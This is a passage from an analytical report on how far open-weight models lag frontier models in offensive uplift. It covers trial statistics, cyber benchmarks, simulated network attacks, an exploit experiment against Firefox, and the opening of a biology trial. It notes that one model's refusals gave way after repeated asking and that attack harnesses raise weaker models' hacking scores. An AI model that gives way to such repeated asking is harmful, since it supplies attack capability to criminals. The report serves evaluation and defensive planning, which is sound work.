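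The open model also needs retesting as techniques improve. It can reach task parity months after its release, when someone finds a better way to use weights that are already on thousands of hard drives.

In an uplift trial, the participants have to draw out the model's capabilities themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all volunteers four hours of training in how to use language models, yet 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. That is probably realistic for novices, but the team warns against treating the trial's result as a worst case.

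### Showing that the difference is small

Suppose that 50 novices attempt the task with the frontier model and 25 succeed, and that 50 others attempt it with an open model and 20 succeed. An ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.3), but this doesn't show that the models are equally helpful. With so few people, the same data are compatible with the open model being 26 percentage points worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes the general point that a non-significant result fits both real equivalence and a study too small to find the difference.

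Very large samples create the opposite problem, because a test for any difference at all would fail to find parity between two models that are the same for every practical purpose. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough that an effect far too small to matter could be statistically significant.

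Both problems go away if researchers ask whether the difference is smaller than some margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to set it before they see the data. An *equivalence* test checks that the two models differ by no more than the margin. A *non-inferiority* test checks only that one model is not worse than the other by more than the margin. Task parity calls for a non-inferiority test, because an open model that helps attackers more than the frontier model did has also caught up.

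Write *p*<sub>F</sub> for the chance of success with the frontier model, *p*<sub>O</sub> for the chance with the open model and *b* for the chance with the baseline. The difference in uplift is

(*p*<sub>F</sub> − *b*) − (*p*<sub>O</sub> − *b*) = *p*<sub>F</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>

A useful parity trial has three groups, one for each model and one with search only. The two models' uplifts could in principle be compared without the search-only group, because the baseline cancels out, but that group is needed to tell whether both models add 18 points or both add nothing.

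With a margin δ, the researchers start from the assumption that the open model is worse by at least δ. They compute an upper limit for *p*<sub>F</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub> that would be too low only 5% of the time, and they claim parity if this limit is below δ. If the models are in fact equal, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>F</sub>) + *p*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>O</sub>)] / δ²

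The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly claiming parity, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance (the *power* of the trial) of confirming parity when it is real. With success near 50% for both models, the term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A margin of 10 points makes δ² equal to 0.01. So n = 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.01, which is about 310 people per group, or about 930 in total with a search-only group of the same size.

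Small changes in these assumptions make the trial much larger.

| Success with frontier model | True shortfall of open model | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 10 points | about 310 |
| 50% | 3 points | 10 points | about 630 |
| 50% | none | 5 points | about 1,240 |
| 20% | none | 3.6 points | about 1,530 |
| 5% | none | 2 points | about 1,470 |

The row with 20% success matches the novice in the earlier invented example, who had a 2% chance with search and a 20% chance with the frontier model. A margin of 10 points would be far too wide there, because an open model that gave only 8 of the 18 points of uplift would fall exactly at the limit. Requiring the open model to keep four-fifths of the uplift gives a margin of 3.6 points, which requires a trial with about five times as many people as the standard calculation gives.

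Most real trials are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split between two groups and success rates near 50%, researchers could reliably confirm parity only to within about 24 percentage points.

Choosing a sample size is difficult because nobody knows the success rates beforehand. Hong and colleagues recruited about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% would complete the core laboratory tasks with search and 40.4% with AI. Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Actual completion was around 5% to 7% in both groups, and the team later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

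*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. Using a 0.5% error rate in the one-sided parity test raises the basic sample size from 310 to about 585 people per group.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power is the wrong goal for uplift studies. After a trial run of its protocol with volunteers, it concludes that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for such studies. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes what people do, since regulators do not currently use these studies for yes-or-no decisions. Description is better at showing where a model helps and where its user gets stuck. But whether the window has closed is a yes-or-no question, and a defender with a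 limited budget needs some answer to it.

A trial too small to establish that two models give the same uplift can still show how large a difference it has ruled out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reported the smallest margin at which its data would support a claim of equivalence, so that readers could judge whether that margin was small enough. For the 25 and 20 successes out of 50, the margin is 26 percentage points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to run on cheaper hardware, calculates how many test items published claims of equivalence would have needed. It calls a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the test used fewer items than that, without calling the claim false.

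The same check is useful for automated tests, with tasks in place of people. AISI's comparison used 70 short hacking tasks. If the results on each task were independent and success was near 50%, one attempt per task would establish parity to within about 21 points. The real comparison is more precise because it used repeated attempts and gave both models the same tasks. But only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so solving or failing a single one changes the expert-level score by 12.5 points.

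The non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity, which suits a scientist better than a defender. If a defender believes open models are still behind when they aren't, the defences may not be ready in time. The opposite mistake mainly costs money. A better rule for defenders would have three outcomes. They would treat the window as closed if the whole range of plausible differences in uplift lies below the margin, and as open if the whole range lies above it. Otherwise, they would treat it as possibly closed and prepare as if it were closed.

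### What each instrument can show

An adequate trial needs hundreds or thousands of people, so most evidence about parity comes from cheaper methods. The times and costs below are rough.

| Instrument | What it can show about uplift | Main cost | Time to repeat with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether the model has the information | Experts to write the questions | Hours |
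| Automated tasks | What the model can do alone on one step | Building tasks, then a few dollars per task | Hours or days |
| Simulated environments | Whether the model can link many steps together | Expert design, then up to about $100 per run | Days |
| Expert judgement | How good a person's plan looks with and without the model | Specialists' time | Weeks |
| Uplift trials | Uplift itself, on the proxy task | Hundreds of people, often paid and supervised | Months |
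| Incident records | Whether real attackers use a model, and for what | Investigation and sharing of reports | Not repeatable on demand |

Knowledge tests are the least direct measure of uplift. Hong and colleagues point out that experts usually write the questions, in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Two models could get the same score but differ a good deal in how well they explain a procedure to a beginner. The tests can still show that a model lacks some necessary knowledge.

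An automated task comes closest to measuring uplift when the model can do nearly all the work, as in parts of hacking, because a novice using the model then succeeds almost as often as the model does alone. In laboratory work a person has to do the physical steps, so the model's score on a written task is a much less reliable guide to what that person will achieve.

Simulated environments test whether a model can carry out a sequence of steps. AISI's "cyber ranges" are artificial networks built for practice attacks. One has a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI runs each model ten times and counts the steps it completes. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, evaluators can't tell from the score whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track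 of a long plan.

Expert judgement lets researchers study tasks that nobody is allowed to carry out. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 participants with little or no relevant coursework. Some wrote plans with a search engine, some with the AI model, and others wrote with search first and then revised with the model. Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed. The team called uplift material only if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The study used 67 experts, and the team accepts that needing so many makes the method hard to scale. The ratings are also predictions about plans that nobody executed, and the forecasts for the laboratory trial show how wrong informed predictions can be.

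An uplift trial measures uplift directly but takes a long time. Volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 four-hour laboratory sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total for 153 people. Developers released new models during the trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The first session was in June 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. If open models trail by around four months, as Epoch AI estimated for general ability, they could have matched the tested models before anyone outside the project read the results.

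It is also getting harder to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI-written answers, and people in the control group can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the search group still reported some use. Such contamination makes measured uplift too small, and it could make two models look equal if it affects one comparison more than the other.

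Of the measures here, only incident records involve real attackers. They are useful for setting thresholds, and Gupta and colleagues used the history of past attacks and attempts to decide how likely a plan must be to succeed before it causes concern. They are much less useful for working out when two models reached parity, partly because the capability has already spread by the time incidents are common. Police may also establish that a thief used a model, but they can rarely establish what the thief would have managed without it. Using a closed model leaves logs with its developer, while running a model on a private machine doesn't, so a lack of incidents involving open models is weak evidence that criminals aren't using them. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest watching indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed models and modified versions that people post publicly.

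### Calibrating cheap tests against a few trials

Quick tests measure something other than uplift, and trials are too slow to run on every model. One way around this is to run both on a few models and use the results to convert test scores into uplift.

Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with a model that scores 40 on an automated test, and 30% of the time with a model that scores 70. A new open model scores 55. If success follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, novices would succeed about 18% of the time with the new model. If they succeed 2% of the time with search alone, the new model's uplift would be about 16 percentage points. The test costs a few hundred dollars and takes a day, so researchers could repeat it for every release.

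With 100 novices in each group, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of about 13% to 24%. Two points also can't show whether the curve has the right shape, but a trial of a third model with a score between the other two would test that. The translation from test scores to uplift holds only for one kind of actor and one task, and it is unreliable for scores far outside the range of the trials. If manual skill is the obstacle, the curve may be flat, with large gains on the test and almost none in the laboratory.

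Trials give more information per person if they record how far people get as well as whether they finish. Hong and colleagues broke their tasks into 22 intermediate steps, which let them compare the groups even though few people finished. Researchers could calibrate a cheap test against progress through such steps if they check separately that people who get further are also more likely to finish.

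Calibration goes out of date as people get better at using AI and search engines change. Developers also update or withdraw closed models, so a new trial may not be able to include the frontier model that set L. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies that experts proposed, including fixed model versions, shared task libraries and agreed conventions for control groups. Fixed versions matter most for dating task parity. If a frontier developer kept a frozen copy of each major model and let trusted researchers use it with safeguards off, they could compare next year's open models directly with this year's frontier models.

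## Intrusion: open models compared with the frontier on hacking tasks

Hacking tests can run without human participants, and in all the comparisons below the models worked alone. Their success rates are therefore a fair guide to the uplift for novices. Skilled users can correct a slightly weaker model's mistakes, so the lags below probably overstate how long open models take to match the uplift that frontier models give practitioners.

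How far open models trail the frontier also depends on whether the task is finding a flaw, building an exploit, or carrying the attack through to the target machines.

### Short exercises

The 70 short tasks in AISI's mid-2026 comparison cover subjects such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). AISI graded them by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten years.

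GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, so strong results on easy tasks weren't making up for weak results on hard ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI also ran all 96 tasks in its collection with twenty times as many tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

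In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed, though the new figures rest on only two models. The method can also only produce lags that match the release date of a comparable closed model, so a difference of a month or so between two estimates means little.

A more serious limitation is that the lag measured in June couldn't reflect the advances of April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model that appears in June and trails by four months is level with models from February, before those jumps. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same leap.

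The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

Safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but it complied without retraining when asked again a few times. An attacker could use models like these unmodified.

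Open models may not be behind at all on the easier kinds of website flaw. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported a test by A Security, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, which ran its own hacking system with different models against artificial web applications, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five closed models, each found 12 (86%) per run.

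The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test left out Anthropic's strongest hacking models. The company's system also did part of the work by giving each model a list of 100 leads to follow. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. None of these figures includes the cost of the rest of the system. The test does support the conclusion that, for common web flaws and with good supporting software, the choice between an open model and most closed ones no longer matters much.

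Lawfare describes an earlier independent assessment that compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in late January 2026, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in the last weeks of 2025. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The clearest case of apparent parity with the frontier is on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws in real software. A model has to write an input that crashes the faulty program but not the corrected version. *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.ai published with the weights, reports a score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's best model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card lists the Anthropic model as Fable 5, while KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives the same score to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is more plausible,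 since Fable's safeguards would interfere with many of these tasks.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, which would make the lag about two months. But CyberGym scores now barely distinguish strong models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to identify them, which would limit scores to about 95%. Epoch AI suspected that the real limit was lower and that the benchmark was essentially saturated. It thought Mythos Preview had already reached that point in April. Counting from then, the lag is more than four months.

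The other scores on Z.ai's card fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, but Opus 4.8 is far ahead on harder tests of exploitation.

CyberGym also gives the model a description of the flaw, so the task is closer to reproducing a known problem than to discovering a new one. That is not quite what news reports suggested. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for discovery, so the evidence on it is indirect. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of that increase may come from more spending on searches rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits.

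Some evidence suggests that older and smaller models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages would matter more to a novice, who can't check the results, than to an expert.

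Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That shows open models can find real flaws in quantity. It doesn't measure how far they lag behind the frontier, because nobody has given an open model and Mythos the same code and budget and counted what each found.

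Building exploits is easier to measure, and frontier models are clearly ahead at it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told what the flaw is and tries to reach 16 successive milestones, the highest of which is *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any code the attacker likes. The score is the average share of milestones the model reaches.

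UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The *GLM-5.3* card lists Mythos 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%. Kimi K3 scored a little over 40% as high as these leading American models, but it didn't reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20.

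The two results suggest quite different levels of danger. A model that gets a third of the way to taking over a machine helps only an attacker who can do the rest himself, as a skilled exploit writer might well be able to. The partial score is therefore a better measure of the uplift to experts, and the count of complete exploits is a better measure of the uplift to novices.

Zero out of 41 is also fairly strong evidence of a low success rate. If the flaws are treated as independent trials, a model with a true success rate above about 9% would be very unlikely to fail on all of them. But all 41 are in one component of one browser, so the result may not carry over to other software.

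A month later GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months before. Z.ai reports that both models have the same base and that every gain came from further training. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, a model succeeds only if it achieves code execution. Z.ai used 869 ExploitGym tasks and reported results under two time limits, which it adjusted for how fast each model generates text.

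| Model | Solved within 2 hours | Solved within 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 120 |
| Mythos 5 (Fable 5 on the card) | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 solved 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six. The gap is large, but the open model is no longer in a different class. Epoch AI reports an estimate from the benchmark's developers that only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution in the default setting, so no model can score close to 869.

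The length of this gap in months depends on when a frontier model first reached GLM-5.3's level. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reproduces a social-media post that lists ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The post is weak evidence, but it gives Opus 4.8 a score of 38.1, close to the 40.0 on Z.ai's card, so the scoring is probably similar. If the post is right, GLM-5.3 in August fell slightly short of what Mythos Preview could do in April, and the lag is more than four months.

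The choice of date also affects the lag here. Axios reports that Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after the announcement and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Criminals could get the model around the end of August, which makes the lag nearly five months. Moonshot, by contrast, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights eleven days later. The hosted version already let the British and American testers attempt exploits and attacks, so the model was widely available, in the sense used here, before anyone could download it.

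### A whole attack on a simulated network

Open models trail by more on AISI's 32-step practice network, "The Last Ones", than they do on short tasks. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5. It had kept pace with Opus 4.6 until then, and it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. Opus 4.5 was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2, whose lag on the short tasks was four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag was therefore more than seven months on the network, compared with five on the short tasks. AISI trusts the network figures less because it has few networks and many short tasks, but it saw broadly the same pattern on its other networks.

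Kimi K3 did better, reaching step 17 on average in the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that in AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. By this comparison, Kimi K3 in July was just ahead of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which puts the lag at about five months. The 32 steps are not equally hard, so step 17 may not be halfway in difficulty.

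Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. This was the first sign that a model anyone can download might carry out such an attack alone, so it matters how much we can infer from one success in ten runs.

If Kimi's ten runs were independent, its one success gives an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 44.5% for its true chance of success. An attacker would need an average of about 400 runs to get one success at the lower end of that range, and two or three at the upper end. AISI estimated that a run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If Kimi costs about the same, a successful attack on this network could cost from about $100 to about $18,000 on average.

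Comparisons with other models have the same problem. Mythos Preview completed the network in three of its ten runs in April, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* describes it as the first model to do so. One success against three gives a p-value of about 0.6 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, so these data can't show which model is better. The best American models at the time of the Kimi assessment had succeeded six and seven times out of ten. One success against seven gives a p-value of about 0.02, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

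Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier in completing a full run, which Mythos Preview first did in April, and about five months behind in average progress. It had not matched the reliability of the newer models.

The network is also an easy target because nobody defends it, the attacker starts with a foothold inside, and AISI planted a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A novice who can't get that access would still be unable to carry out the attack.

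A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference between easy and hard networks, according to Mediafax's summary of a November 2026 WIRED report. Vals built two simulated company networks. In the first, a model had to get in through a public website, and in the second, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives across both networks, and a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

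On the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 (87%), above its overall figure, and DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 (68%), below its own. If the two networks count equally in the overall scores, DeepSeek got about 78% on the easier one and the OpenAI model about 75%, so the OpenAI model's entire lead came from the harder network. A run cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with the OpenAI model.

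Two networks are too few to say much about networks in general, and the published summary doesn't give the number of runs. Still, AISI and Vals built their tests separately, and in both, the open models came closest to the frontier on the simpler tasks.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how the consulting firm ranked 18 models on their ability to attack a network. Kimi K3 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 37, about level with Opus 4.8 at 36 and not far below GPT-5.6 Sol at 46. Mythos scored 80. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, a program that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task.

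AISI did no such tuning in its comparison, so a criminal with a good harness might get much more from GLM-5.2 than AISI did. A harness can also help a frontier model, which would preserve some of the gap. But if harnesses mostly help weaker models, as this single case suggests, lags measured without one overestimate how far open models trail the frontier.

### Real browsers

Benchmarks use old flaws and artificial networks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tried an open model on current software. They studied the *patch gap*, the time between when a software project publishes the code of a security fix and when users receive the update. During that time, an attacker can read the fix and learn about a flaw that most users still have.

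The team gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when the version came out. It succeeded on all six. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough for the attack to read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The team framed the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked it.

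The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once everything is in place. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline copy of the target and preliminary testing. The experiment was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, but such a hacker would have to pay for this preparation, know how to do it, or get it from someone else. A criminal group could spread the cost over many attacks. Even the full sum is well below the $1 million of computing that Magic's safety policy assumes for its hypothetical attacker.

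The six successes out of six also overstate how reliable the attacks were. They were not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions depended on the same second flaw, which nobody had published. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, so the experiment should now be harder to repeat.

GLM-5.3 failed to produce a working attack on the current version of Chrome, despite scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The team also spent around $100,000 on this attempt. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later.

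The Firefox experiment shows that an open model, GLM-5.3, has crossed a threshold. Before this, according to the team, an attacker needed considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, to exploit the patch gap. The experiment didn't include a frontier model, so it doesn't measure how far behind GLM-5.3 was. Anthropic has reported that Mythos can do something similar with Windows, where the code of the fixes isn't public. Nobody at Epoch AI had tried that with an open model.

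### One index for hacking

Epoch AI also combines hacking benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. The June 2026 version used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building exploits. They included AISI's short tasks and networks, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index and matched the closed frontier's score from 6 to 7 months earlier.

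It isn't entirely clear from that phrase which date the months are counted back from. GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier of January or February if they are counted from its release in August, or that of March or April if they are counted from the estimate's publication in mid-October. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, so the first reading puts GLM-5.3 before the big jump and the second puts it close to the jump. The ExploitBench comparison above fits the second reading better, but the index also includes CyberGym and the short tasks.

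The range of one month probably understates the uncertainty. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Many of the underlying scores come from the developers' own documents. The scoring rules also differ. Most benchmarks in the index use a model's success rate on the first try, but OpenAI's network exercises count a success if any of sixteen attempts works.

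The index includes AISI's tests, so it doesn't independently confirm AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. It is still a useful check because it is more recent. AISI's June comparison covered models too old to have caught up with the April jump, but by October the index could have shown open models closing the gap faster or slower than before. The index's estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the long end of AISI's range and longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability in May.

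### How fast the frontier is moving

ExploitBench was a useful measure of the frontier for only a few months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 100% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In OpenAI's tests, the model also scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The rebuilt version is a better test of when open models catch up, because an open model might reach 100% on the old one while still being well behind on new flaws.

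Scores on other tests have risen at the same pace. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, requires a model to complete an attack from beginning to end. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 0%, Opus 4.8 at 16.6%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Mythos 5 at 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

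AISI had hoped to stay ahead of this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The network had no planted route to the goal, and its protections resembled those of a well-run business. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

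Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results that AISI published on 1 December. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no further guidance, and two succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
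| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much less likely to be luck than one in ten. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate starts at about 74%. It is still uncertain how closely the network resembles a real one.

Part of the answer is that a faulty setting gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to its explanation, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models still had no passwords, but they began from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise". The network was small, had no real users and, unlike those of most organisations, didn't use cloud services. It also had no security staff watching it, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the software lacked updates from September onwards.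 The safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models were also off.

However, AISI thinks the results are a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. Zero Energy is evidence of what the models do alone. AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker, so the uplift to practitioners and experts is unknown. For a novice, a model that succeeds every time after a start like this would provide very large uplift on everything except getting in.

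The published results cover three OpenAI models and no open-weight one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cited AISI's estimate that open models lag by 4 to 6 months and concluded that abilities comparable to Astra's will probably be in open models during 2027. Given GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, that lag would put the date between mid-March and mid-May. This applies a lag measured on other tasks to a jump that no open model has yet had time to repeat, which is the inference AISI cautioned against in July. The date could also be earlier, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench within two months.

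The lags in the table below are the times between release dates unless the last column gives another basis. The lags for GLM-5.3 use its announcement date, and using the release date of its weights would add about two weeks.

| Subtask | Open model | Closest frontier model | Lag | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common web flaws, planted | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | Five closed models, none from Anthropic | None found | One company's test, 14 flaws per application |
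| Reproducing a known flaw (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5, perhaps Mythos Preview | 2 to 4 months | Benchmark close to saturation |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 4 and 5 months | Doesn't reflect the jump in April 2026 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3 | Slightly below Mythos Preview | More than 4 months | Frontier score comes from a social-media post |
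| Progress through "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | About 5 and just under 7 months | Steps differ in difficulty |
| One complete run of "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | About 3 months | One success in ten runs |
| Hacking overall (Cyber ECI, Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Not named | 6 to 7 months | Unclear which date the months run back from |
| Attacking current Firefox | GLM-5.3, successful on six versions | None tested | Unknown | No frontier model for comparison |
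| Attacking current Chrome | GLM-5.3, unsuccessful | None tested | Unknown | Better prompts or newer models might succeed |
| Hardened network (Zero Energy) | None tested | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown, NCSC expects 2027 | Forecast from lags on other tasks |

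## Weapons assistance: trials with people and tests of laboratory knowledge

A person has to do the physical steps of laboratory work, so trials with people matter more in biology than in hacking. In February 2026, two teams published biology trials with novices and the same generation of frontier models. One found no clear gain from the models, and the other found a large gain. Comparisons between open-weight and frontier models mostly rely on tests that the models take alone, so it is often unclear how much uplift an open model provides when it catches up on those tests.

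### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave their 153 volunteers five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team calls three of these tasks the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Most volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

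An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial comes close to measuring the effect of mid-2025 frontier models without safeguards.

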